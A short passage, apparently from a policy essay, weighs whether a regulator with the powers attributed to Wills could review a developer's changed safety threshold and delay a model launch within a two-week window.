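A supervisor with the powers Wills describes could ask for the documents, compare the threshold with those of other developers and order the company to wait. It would have to do this in two weeks, with staff who understood the test well enough to judge whether network monitoring justified the change. If they could not decide in time, the outcome would depend on whether the law let the company launch the model before they reached a decision.
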